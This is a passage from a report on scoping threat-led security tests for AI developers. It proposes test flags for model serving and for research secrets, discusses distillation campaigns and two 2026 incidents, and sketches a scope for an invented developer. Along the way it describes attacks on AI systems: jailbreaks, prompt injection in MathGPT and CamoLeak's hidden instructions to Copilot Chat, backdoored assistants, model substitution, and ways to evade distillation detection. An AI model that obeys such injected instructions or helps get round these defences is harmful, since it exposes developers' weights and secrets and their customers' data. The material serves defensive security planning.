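Even a parallel test could interrupt the main run if defenders responded by shutting down the cluster. FAI notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack, so defenders might also hesitate too long. The control team could ask for a standing rule that it be consulted before anyone halts the main run in any incident. If defenders asked to stop the run during a test, the team could record their decision and reveal the test before the run was halted.

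## Flags for inference serving

Serving is the part of an AI developer's operations most like a bank's payment system, because customers notice an outage within seconds. Unlike a payment system, it also holds an asset that an intruder can copy.

### The path of a request

Developers' systems differ, but a typical request from a customer's software goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Gateway:** The request arrives over the internet with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. The gateway checks the key, the account's usage limits and the name of the model the customer wants.
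2. **Input filter:** A program, often a smaller AI model, looks for malicious requests and blocks them.
3. **Instructions:** The system adds standing instructions ahead of the customer's text.
4. **Model server:** A routing program passes the request to a machine that has the right model in memory. The machine's accelerators calculate the answer one token at a time.
5. **Output filter:** Another program checks the answer.
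6. **Return:** The gateway sends the answer to the customer and records the usage.

RAND recommends secret standing instructions at SL2, input filters at SL3 and output filters at SL4, but considers them less reliable than most other measures on its lists.

This path is hard to isolate because a model server normally needs the weights in readable form to calculate with them, even if the stored file is encrypted, and a large service has many such servers. The path also has to start at an address anyone can reach. RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Even RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts models in production use from complete network isolation, and RAND called for more research on how to serve customers at that level.

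A partial remedy is an interface that accepts only text and returns only tokens, so that customers have no direct access to the weights. But the software behind the interface can have flaws. RAND cites ShellTorch, an attack that let intruders run their own code on TorchServe, a program for serving models.

### Customers and internal users

A developer also serves models to its own staff and to AI agents that carry out tasks for them. These users may have access to a stronger, unreleased model. Their conversations can contain unpublished research, and the agents may have permission to change code or start experiments. An intruder would usually gain much more by taking over one of these internal accounts than by taking over a customer's.

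Internal requests may take a shorter path with fewer filters, because the developer trusts its employees and some of them need to study the model without restrictions. RAND advises against this for sufficiently capable models. At SL3, it recommends having no separate interface that bypasses the usual limits and monitoring.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues keep the strongest models inside weight enclaves and let staff reach them through a controlled interface. Experiments by AI models would run in confined environments outside the enclaves. To reduce the data that leaves an enclave, they suggest, among other measures, that the strongest model send out only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. An intruder who altered such a plan in transit could misdirect research without reaching the weights.

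The scope should therefore list internal and external serving as separate systems, each with its own flags. If the testers attacked only the external system, the developer might learn little about the internal one, which runs its best model.

### Four flags for serving

These flags are constructed from the ECB's rules and do not come from a published scope.

| Flag | Security aspect | What the testers must do | Evidence |
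|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Confidentiality | Read an invented conversation from a serving machine's memory or from stored records | Secret codes from the conversation, and a record of where the testers found them |
| Settings | Integrity | Change the filter settings or standing instructions for a test account | The settings before and after, and the answer to an agreed request |
| Substitution | Authenticity | Make a different model answer the test account under the expected name | An agreed sentence that only the substitute produces |
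| Withdrawal | Availability | Show that they could withdraw a model from service, without doing so | A record of their rights, and a dummy model that they withdrew using the same rights |

**Conversation.** If testers found the conversation in stored records, it would show an intruder could read customers' past requests. Finding it in an accelerator's memory would be more serious, because the weights are there too. RAND describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights or answers. The developer should record the two results separately.

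For the memory version, the control team could turn off record-keeping for the test account and have it send a new code every minute. The gateway and filters also handle the conversation in readable form, so the testers would have to show that they found the code on the model server. To keep the testers from seeing real customers' conversations in a busy server's memory, the control team could set up one server exactly like the others and send it only test accounts' requests.

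**Settings.** The control team could add a rule that blocks a nonsense word for the test account, and the testers would try to remove the rule, so nobody needs to switch off a real safety filter. For standing instructions, they could add a line that makes the model end every answer with an agreed word. The test account's settings must be in the same system and need the same approvals as real customers' settings, or the result will not apply to real accounts.

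**Substitution.** Customers choose a model by name, and the routing program decides which machine answers. An intruder who controls it could send a hospital's requests to a weaker model or to one with a backdoor. Integrity checks on stored weights might not detect this, since the substitute could be an unaltered file that the developer had approved for another purpose. The control team could prepare a dummy model that always returns the same sentence, and limit the rerouting to the test account.

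**Withdrawal.** A developer needs a way to quickly withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and an intruder could misuse that control. This flag closely follows the ECB's example for the SWIFT network, in which testers show that they could stop payments without stopping any.

The flag has to specify the size of the outage. The right to stop servers in one data centre might only slow the service down, so the testers should show that their rights cover every region. Staff might also restore a withdrawn model within minutes, so after the testers withdraw a dummy model, the control team could follow the normal procedure for restoring it and see whether the testers can prevent this. The developer would still not learn how its real service would recover under a full load of customers.

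### What confidential computing protects

Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer usually has to decrypt data to process it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data while it is being processed. The processor sets aside an area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read.

Thiergart and colleagues describe how this should work on an accelerator. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator blocks the host, the computer that controls it, from the relevant part of the accelerator's memory, and only then decrypts the data. After the calculation, it encrypts the result before giving the host access again.

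According to RAND, a protected area can keep weights secret only if it withstands physical attacks and the key to the weights is created inside it and never leaves. The area must also run only signed code that specialists have checked in advance and that can output nothing except the model's answer.

If all this worked, an intruder with full control of the host still could not read the conversation or the weights in the accelerator's memory. A developer could test this by giving the testers administrator rights on the host as a leg-up. The ECB's advice against leg-ups that hand over a flag would not rule this out, because the protection is supposed to withstand that access.

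Confidential computing would help less with the other three flags. An administrator could still switch the machine off, and someone who controlled the gateway could still change an account's settings. It could help against substitution if each server had to prove which model and code it was running, and a component other than the routing program checked the proof.

Thiergart and colleagues reported three main gaps in the commercial accelerators available in March 2026:

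- **Dependence on the host's processor:** On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, code verification depends on the host's main processor, as memory isolation does.
- **Physical attacks:** Manufacturers exclude these from the threats their protections are designed to stop.
- **Combined operations:** Nothing prevents an intruder from combining several permitted operations to leak data. RAND gives a simple example of the danger: code that reads a single weight looks harmless, but someone who runs it often enough can copy them all.

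The draft mentions two possible solutions to the last problem. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, checks that an accelerator performs its tasks in an approved order and removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, a developer could allow only large, fixed blocks of operations that it has checked for leaks, both alone and in combination. This would not require the chip manufacturer's help, but it could make the developer's software more complicated.

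Chips released since March may have closed some of these gaps, so a developer should check its own hardware before it writes the flag. If it already knows that an administrator can read the accelerator's memory, it would learn nothing new from giving testers a leg-up to the host. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth among all AI security priorities, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth.

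### Copying a model through ordinary queries

An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In model extraction, one of two methods RAND distinguishes, the attacker works out the model's weights from a large number of its answers. Researchers have used normal customer access to recover one part of the weights of several OpenAI models this way. Expert opinions on whether anyone could extract a whole model ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

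The second method, distillation, does not require the weights. The attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

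Anthropic has published most of the figures. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, the figure for Alibaba was 151 million (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*). The September figure may include the exchanges reported in June, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice.

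That month, the US government's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) made similar accusations, naming six companies that it said had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It described "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. When a developer blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another, and the companies check the quality of the answers in case the developer has degraded them. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

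Anthropic and OpenAI have their own interests in making these accusations, since they compete with the accused companies, and Anthropic has asked lawmakers to penalise those companies. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. At least one date in the agencies' account is also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

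The claim that large-scale copying takes place seems well supported, since two developers and three agencies report it. Its value to the companies is much less certain. Counts of exchanges do not show how much a model improved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI industry relies on the practice.

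### Should copying be a flag?

The main argument for a flag is that the developer loses something. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Distillation could help a company overcome a shortage of computing capacity, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The strongest models are also targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was illicit distillation.

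RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model, and distillation is one reason the SL5 draft counts outputs as critical assets. A test that looked only for break-ins would not cover it.

The main argument against such a flag is that the testers would not have compromised a system. They would send requests and receive answers, which is what the service is for. A flag also needs a clear point at which the testers have reached it, and there is no obvious number of answers at which a model has been copied. Training an imitation to find out would be expensive and would give the developer another model to protect.

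Some copying also happens where the developer cannot see it. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some companies bought users' transcripts from resellers, and others secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Martindale (2026) explains in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but purchased conversations are much harder to deal with. Lawfare doubts anyone can suppress the grey market while it is so profitable.

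The objections justify keeping "copy the model" out of the scope, but a narrower exercise could test whether the developer notices many false accounts working together. The campaign Anthropic described in June averaged about 1,160 exchanges per account. Even if it lasted only two months, that is fewer than 20 a day, which many ordinary customers would exceed. A limit on each account would do little, so RAND also recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users.

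The testers' target could be to collect 100,000 usable answers to an agreed set of harmless questions within 14 days, without the defenders linking the accounts. They would need about 360 accounts, each sending 20 requests a day. They would collect answers at less than a fortieth of the average daily rate in the June case, so the defenders might miss them even if they would notice a full campaign. If the testers succeeded, the developer could repeat the exercise at a higher rate.

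The word "usable" matters because the US agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The control team would have to compare a sample of the answers the testers receive with those a normal account receives. Anthropic already measures its defences by the data that distillers obtain. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new methods reduce this data by around 90 to 99%, based on early evidence.

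The developer should report this exercise separately from the four serving flags, so that nobody mistakes a large collection of answers for a break-in. But if the testers got access by stealing a customer's API key, that theft is an ordinary security failure and belongs in the main report.

### Testing the system and testing the model

Developers also hire people to try to get harmful answers from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon, by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests to get past its safeguards. A jailbreak does not meet the settings flag, because that flag tests whether an intruder can change the model's filters and instructions. A jailbreak test shows how well those controls work as the developer left them.

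A developer needs both jailbreak tests and threat-led tests, but on different schedules. Each new model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the developer has to repeat jailbreak tests for every release. The gateway and the approval rules behind it may stay much the same between models. A threat-led test that spent its twelve weeks on jailbreaks could leave the gateway and those rules unexamined.

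Attackers can still get into a system through carefully worded requests. RAND describes MathGPT, an application that used a model to turn users' questions into computer code, which it then ran. An attacker's request made it run code that exposed the application's private settings. An internal AI agent with permission to change filters could be open to similar manipulation. The scope should let testers try this, and they would reach the settings flag only if the agent actually made the change, not if it just said it had.

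## Flags for algorithmic secrets

An AI developer can keep its best model on a few guarded servers, but its researchers have to discuss the techniques that produced the model, write them down and turn them into code. A training technique may therefore be in a code repository, a set of slides, a chat channel and a dozen people's memories at once, and a thief could get it from any one of them.

### What counts as a secret and how it leaks

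In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them more efficient or easier to deploy. The definition leaves out model weights, raw datasets and anything already public. It covers three categories:

- **Training insights** change what a developer trains or how it does so. They include new model designs, better ways to clean data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance will change with computing power, model size and data.
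- **Post-training insights** improve a model after the main training run, usually at low cost. One well-known example, now public, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful.
- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. A developer might compress the model, or surround it with software that lets it use tools.

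Four properties affect how easily a secret leaks. The last column of the table applies them to a threat-led test.

| Property | A secret is harder to protect when | Consequence for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences are enough to convey it | Testers can prove they have it by describing it, without copying a file |
| Access | Many employees need it for their work | Testers have more accounts and people to target |
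| Medium | It exists in several forms, such as code, documents and memory | A flag on one form says little about the others |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from how the model behaves | Testing for break-ins does not cover this kind of leak |

A secret's value to a thief also depends on how widely it applies to other models and how long it will stay useful before someone else discovers or improves on it. A developer could use these two properties to decide which research projects to test. RAND does not say which insights deserve protection.

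Valuable secrets can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

### What the experts feared most

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part in the study, ten in person and ten in their own time, and RAND interviewed eight experts individually. The participants judged which attacks each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, could carry out, and how well defences would work. RAND combined yes-or-no ratings into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the scores for attacks and defences to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

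The resulting catalogue contains 44 attack methods. RAND had already listed 38 of them in its work on model weights, and six are specific to insights:

- drawing secrets out of employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- obtaining them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

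Only the last of these requires the attacker to corrupt an AI system. The others mostly exploit people's ability to see, hear and remember a good idea.

The workshop participants were most worried about human intelligence, or getting information through people. It includes bribery, planted job candidates and employees who say too much at a conference. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

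This ranking is based on informed opinion, not a count of real thefts. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the group may have known more about espionage than about how AI researchers share their work. The appendix that the report cites for the full scores covers another subject, so outsiders cannot see how far ahead human intelligence attacks were. The ratings also predate recent AI hacking tools, which strengthen the case for testing technical routes.

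### Why secrets are hard to put in a scope

Under the European Commission's definition, a flag has to be in a computer system, so a conversation cannot be one. People and buildings can still be part of the route to a flag. The Commission requires an external test team to have skills in deceiving staff and entering premises, and the team's attack plan has to set ethical limits on deception.

A tester posing as a job recruiter might persuade a researcher to reveal a password, then use it to log in and reach a flag. If the researcher instead explains an unpublished training method in conversation, the tester has obtained a real secret without reaching any flag.

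It is safer to put the flags in computer systems, and let testers use deception to reach them within the limits in the attack plan, than to define a flag as getting an employee to reveal a secret. An AI developer that runs such a test voluntarily could do the latter, because the EU rules do not bind it, but the testers would learn real secrets and the defenders would have no record of the conversation to study afterwards.

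The developer has to decide which secrets to include in the scope. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that organisations might not be able to rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels", because important insights can be small and easy to pass on. A list of the ten best techniques would soon be out of date. It would also be worth stealing, and executives, testers and perhaps an authority would read the scope document that contained it.

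### Compartments

RAND's main answer to the problem is compartmentalisation. A compartment is a group of related secrets with its own list of people who may see them. An intruder who breaks into one compartment should not be able to reach the rest, and few employees should know enough to reproduce the developer's whole method.

RAND describes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the attackers OC1 to OC5. It illustrates them with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. A researcher on the company's data team wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

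| Level | How the researcher gets an answer | What an intruder in the researcher's account could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | The researcher logs in to the training team's repository | The full recipe and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | A manager asks the training team's leader, who shares only a summary | The data team's material and the summary |
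| ISL3 | The training compartment sends a cleaned-up summary through a monitored channel | The same, but attempts to collect more from other compartments should raise an alert |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark identifying its recipient | The same, with the recipe encrypted under keys that the data team's systems do not hold |
| ISL5 | Staff carry the summary between isolated sites on removable media | The same, with no network connection to the recipe |

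The boundary depends on managers' judgement at ISL2, but computer systems enforce it from ISL3 onwards, which gives testers a definite target. At ISL4, RAND recommends independent assessments and red-team exercises for each compartment, in which assessors look for ways around its boundary.

A flag for algorithmic secrets should usually target an access boundary rather than a particular secret. The training team may replace its recipe next month, but the rule about who can open its repository will probably stay the same. Testing that rule also provides evidence about how well everything in the repository is protected, including techniques the control team doesn't know about.

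At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword that gives no clue to its contents, so the scope document could say "obtain a planted code from compartment ALPINE" without revealing what ALPINE's researchers have discovered. The control team would keep the explanation of the codewords separately.

A developer without compartments could not use this kind of flag. If every employee can open every repository, the developer already knows that one stolen account exposes them all, and it should set up boundaries before paying anyone to attack them.

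### Three flags

The flags below are constructions based on the European Commission's rules and RAND's report. All three concern confidentiality.

| Flag | What the testers must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note | Read an invented research note in a restricted project | The note's false result and a random code from its text |
| Boundary | Start with an account in one compartment and obtain a code stored in another | The code, the access records and any alerts |
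| Assistant | Make an internal AI assistant reveal the planted note to an account that cannot open it | The assistant's answer, the files it searched and a failed attempt to open the note directly |

One flag is a planted note. The control team writes a short account of a made-up experiment and stores it with real research, under the same permissions. The testers can start from outside the company and use any permitted route. They do not have to copy the file, since a thief could read the note on a screen and remember the result.

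RAND recommends a similar technique, called a canary trap, at ISL4. The developer makes slightly different versions of a sensitive document and watches for them outside the company. If one turns up, the differences help identify who leaked it. A planted note can serve both as a canary trap and as a flag, which shows whether testers could get in.

Secrets exist in several forms, so one note is not enough. The control team could put notes with different codes in the code repository, the document system, a private chat channel and the minutes of a research meeting. The codes the testers brought back would show which of these places they had reached. RAND also mentions abandoned repositories and drafts of conference talks, which a developer might forget to protect.

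The control team has to decide how much to tell the testers. If it gives them the note's title, the flag tests only whether they can gain access. If it tells them only the subject, they also have to search for the note, as a real thief would. But an invented note does not test whether a thief could recognise a valuable idea among thousands of ordinary ones. Recognising one takes expertise in AI, which a security testing firm may not have.

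A false result could also mislead the developer's own staff, who might waste computing time on follow-up experiments. The control team could reduce this risk by describing a minor improvement to an obsolete model. At least one senior researcher would need to know about the test, check that the note was believable and harmless, and quietly discourage anyone who wanted to build on it.

This flag would barely test the limits on outgoing data that protect model weights, because a two-page note contains about 5 KB of text. Even RAND's suggested SL3 limit would let 20 GB a year leave the store of a 2 TB model, enough for four million such notes.

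**Boundary.** The control team gives the testers an ordinary researcher's account in one compartment as a leg-up, and the testers try to obtain a code from another compartment. The leg-up does not give away the flag, because the account is not supposed to have access to the second compartment.

The scope should allow both of the main ways to cross the boundary. Testers could look for a technical gap, such as a database or backup that both compartments use. They could also pose as the researcher and ask the other team for more detail than the researcher needs. If an employee sent them the code, they would have reached the flag even though every computer had worked as intended.

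The control team should record whether the monitoring system detected the testers' activity. RAND expects an ISL3 system to treat an unusual pattern of requests between compartments as a warning sign.

This flag measures how far an intruder could get from one stolen account, not whether the developer drew the boundaries in sensible places. A summary that the rules allow might still give away the main idea, and a researcher who works in both compartments doesn't have to cross a boundary. The result also applies only to the crossings the testers tried. Five compartments have 20 possible crossings, counting each direction separately, so the developer might test those between compartments that share the most staff or systems.

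**Assistant.** Staff at AI developers use AI assistants that can search internal code and documents. An assistant may have wider access than any one employee. If it does not check who is asking, it can give restricted material to someone who could not open the original. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier AI companies are increasingly concerned about this.

They cite CamoLeak, a flaw researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot Chat. An attacker could use hidden instructions to the assistant to extract code and passwords from a victim's private repositories.

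For this flag, the testers would use an account outside the restricted project and ask the assistant questions that only the planted note answers. The note includes a random code because a model can invent a plausible result. The assistant might also paraphrase the note and leave out the code, so the control team should accept the false result as evidence if it is too specific to guess. If the testers cannot open the note directly but the assistant reveals its contents, this would show that the assistant bypassed the permissions, and that the control team had not simply set them wrongly.

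The flag tests material that an assistant looks up to answer a question. It doesn't test what the assistant learned in training, because a recently planted note was not in the training data. RAND advises developers at ISL2 to review any use of sensitive insights as training data. To test that review, the control team would have to plant a note before a training run and wait for the finished model, which could take longer than the test itself.

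The flag also would not reveal a backdoor that made the assistant leak secrets, because testers who did not know the trigger could question the assistant for weeks without activating the backdoor.

### The Cathedral intrusion

News broke in October 2026 that researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the researchers' AI agents got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws under set rules.

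*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), gives a fuller account based on Washington Post reporting. The researchers reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic says they entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but did not reach model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models.

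Cathedral argues this shows that ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that defences have fallen far behind new attack methods. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

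Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The 12 hours may therefore cover only the route that worked. Anthropic also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Each company has reasons to present the case in its own favour. Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and the US government, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who read a draft of Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said many companies struggle with the risks of connecting outside software to their systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its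 suppliers better.

A scope drawn around weights would have covered very little of this. Testers could have got in through the same business software, but if they had got as far as Cathedral did, they would have reported reaching no flag. Their report might have mentioned the chats and meeting notes as a side issue.

The flags for secrets would have been more informative if the scope had listed chat and meeting records among the systems that support research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name Slack as an example of a supplier that handles material containing insights. A note planted in a restricted research channel would have shown whether the intruders could read such material. Without one, this is unclear, since people can discuss advanced models without revealing how to build them.

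Agreed flags would also have narrowed the dispute. A bug bounty programme sets rules for outsiders but does not normally define a successful attack on the whole company. In a threat-led test, the two sides would have agreed beforehand which records mattered, what would prove access and what would count as detection by the defenders. They could still have argued about the importance of the result, but probably less about what had happened.

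### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In the second case, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and, by OpenAI's estimate, installed it about two days earlier. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a Justice Department press release.

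The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that the engineer entered the conference room without authority on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television. They also say OpenAI's security staff found a similar device in a bag with the engineer's wallet and identification. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that OpenAI dismissed the engineer. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny. No court has established who planted the recorder or why.

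A test scoped only to a model's weights would not have covered the recorder, because a microphone cannot copy weights. It can still capture an executive explaining why a new training method works. RAND lists hidden devices in conference rooms under internal surveillance, one of six attack methods it identifies as specific to insights.

The three flags for secrets would not have covered it either, because they all concern material stored in computers. Testers might plant a recorder to overhear a password and use it to reach a flag, but they would get no credit for the recording itself, even if it contained the developer's most valuable idea.

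Prosecutors say that the engineer's preparation included using a productivity tool to make repeated enquiries about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Many employees have good reasons to look these up, so a developer could not treat every enquiry as suspicious. But it could plant an invented meeting in a restricted calendar and see whether testers could get the details from an internal assistant.

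To test the room, a developer would need an objective outside the European definition of a flag. The testers could try to leave a harmless box with no microphone in an agreed meeting room for a week. The control team would note how the testers got in and whether anyone found the box. Recording would be unwise because it could capture secrets and private conversations, and secretly intercepting speech can be a crime. The developer should report the result separately from the flags. It would learn whether its staff could find a hidden device, but nothing about the risk from someone invited to the meeting who remembers what people say.

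## Putting the scope together and choosing the scenarios

The example scope document in this section is for an invented AI developer. It contains the information the European Commission requires and uses most of the columns in the ECB's templates. The developer has the code name HERON because the ECB requires everyone involved in a test to use a code name for the tested organisation.

HERON has its headquarters in the United States and a research office in the United Kingdom. It keeps the master copies of its model weights in its own building. It rents the machines it uses to train and serve models, and buys its login system and its code, document and chat software from other companies.

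### Functions and systems

| Function | In the test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of weights | Yes | A thief could misuse HERON's best model |
| Training | Yes | Tampering could affect every user of the finished model |
| Serving | Yes | An outage would stop customers' products |
| Research | Yes | Stolen techniques could help a hostile state build stronger models |
| Consumer billing | No | A failure would delay income, but people could keep using the models, and a payment company stores their card numbers |

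Billing is on the list of critical functions because a long failure would seriously damage HERON's finances, but HERON does not plan to test it. The reason for excluding it holds only if billing and serving are separate. If HERON's service automatically cuts off customers who have not paid, an intruder in the billing system could mark every account as unpaid and cause an outage. In that case, the billing system supports serving and belongs in the scope.

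Six systems support the four functions in the test. The jurisdictions are the United States (US), the United Kingdom (GB), Ireland (IE) and Japan (JP).

| System | What it does | Outside provider | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store and its keys | Holds encrypted model files and the keys that decrypt them | None | US |
| Training cluster | Trains models and runs researchers' experiments | Cloud company A | US |
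| Serving fleet | Runs models for customers and staff | Cloud companies A and B | US, IE, JP |
| Code and document stores | Hold source code, research notes, chats and meeting records | Software company C | US, GB |
| Identity provider | Checks who is logging in and what each account may open | Software company D | US, GB, IE, JP |
| Software build pipeline | Turns source code into the signed programs that HERON's machines run | None | US, GB |

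The next table shows which functions depend directly on each system. For example, serving needs source code but gets it through the build pipeline, so only the pipeline counts as a direct dependency.

| System | Custody | Training | Serving | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store and its keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training cluster | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serving fleet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
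| Code and document stores | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identity provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software build pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Custody depends on the training cluster and the serving fleet because both hold copies of weights. HERON's researchers study copies on the training cluster, so research does not depend directly on the weight store.

### Eight flags

HERON uses eight of the 15 flags constructed earlier for weights, training, serving and secrets, with at least one for each system.

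| Flag | System | Security aspect | What the testers must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Weight store | Confidentiality | Read a stand-in file | Secret codes from inside the file |
| Transfer | Weight store | Confidentiality | Send data from the stand-in to an outside machine at an agreed rate, unnoticed | The outside machine's record and the defenders' records |
| Checkpoint | Training cluster | Integrity, authenticity | Make a small parallel run resume from an altered checkpoint | The file's hashes and the run's log |
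| Substitution | Serving fleet | Authenticity | Make a different model answer a test account | A sentence that only the substitute produces |
| Withdrawal | Serving fleet | Availability | Show that they could withdraw a model in every region | A record of their rights, and a dummy model that they withdrew |
| Planted note | Code and document stores | Confidentiality | Read an invented research note | The note's false result and secret code |
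| Boundary | Identity provider | Confidentiality | Gain rights to a compartment that is closed to their account | The identity provider's record of those rights, and a code from the compartment |
| Code | Software build pipeline | Integrity | Get a harmless, unapproved change into a program that a training job runs | The approval records and the program's hash |

The boundary flag is narrower here than in its original form. If the testers tricked a colleague into sending them the code, they would have crossed the boundary without compromising the identity provider, so HERON would record this as a finding but not a captured flag.

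The seven flags left out are alteration, data, halt, accelerator, conversation, settings and assistant. HERON could still add one back. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the intelligence provider and the tested organisation recheck the flags once they know which scenarios they will use.

### Are shared systems targets or only routes?

The identity provider and the build pipeline are the only systems that support all four functions. Neither is a crown jewel in RAND's sense, since neither contains weights.

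Arguably, systems such as the login system do not need flags. Testers may use almost any system as a way in, so they could attack the login system anyway. Taking it over does little harm until the intruder uses it to reach something else. A flag there might also lead testers to spend weeks on a system that a real attacker would bypass with one stolen password.

But suppose the testers took over the identity provider in the last week and had no time to go further. Without a flag there, they might report capturing nothing, even though they could have opened almost any system at HERON. The European Commission also requires preliminary flags for every supporting system in the scope document. HERON could avoid setting these two flags only by leaving the systems off its list, and readers of the document would then miss the two systems that everything else depends on.

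The build pipeline's flag is easier to justify than the identity provider's, because an unapproved program is already a loss of integrity and might be the one that guards the weights. The identity provider's flag mainly measures how far the testers have got. HERON should keep both flags, but it should not count each captured flag as a separate weakness, because one flaw in the login system could give testers the boundary flag, the planted note and the right to withdraw a model.

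### The rules for choosing scenarios

Scenarios determine what testers actually try against the targets that a scope document allows. The European Commission's rules require the intelligence provider to propose scenarios that involve different attackers and methods and that together target every function in scope.

The leader of the control team then selects at least three scenarios, considering the intelligence provider's recommendation, the test managers' views, the testers' judgement of what is feasible, and the organisation's size and risks. At most one scenario may be non-threat-led, or based on a possible future threat, even a fictional one. The final scenarios must cover availability, integrity and confidentiality.

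The ECB generally expects at least six scenario proposals. The selected scenarios need not target every function, but the ECB wants "breadth and depth" among those they do target. The intelligence provider must explain why each attacker would want to attack a particular function, and why it left other attackers out. In the ECB's example table, two criminal groups have a motive to attack a bank's payments, but the cell for a state attacker is empty.

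HERON's intelligence provider might propose these six:

| Scenario | Attacker | Function | Security aspects | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | A foreign intelligence agency | Custody | Confidentiality | Boundary, reading, transfer |
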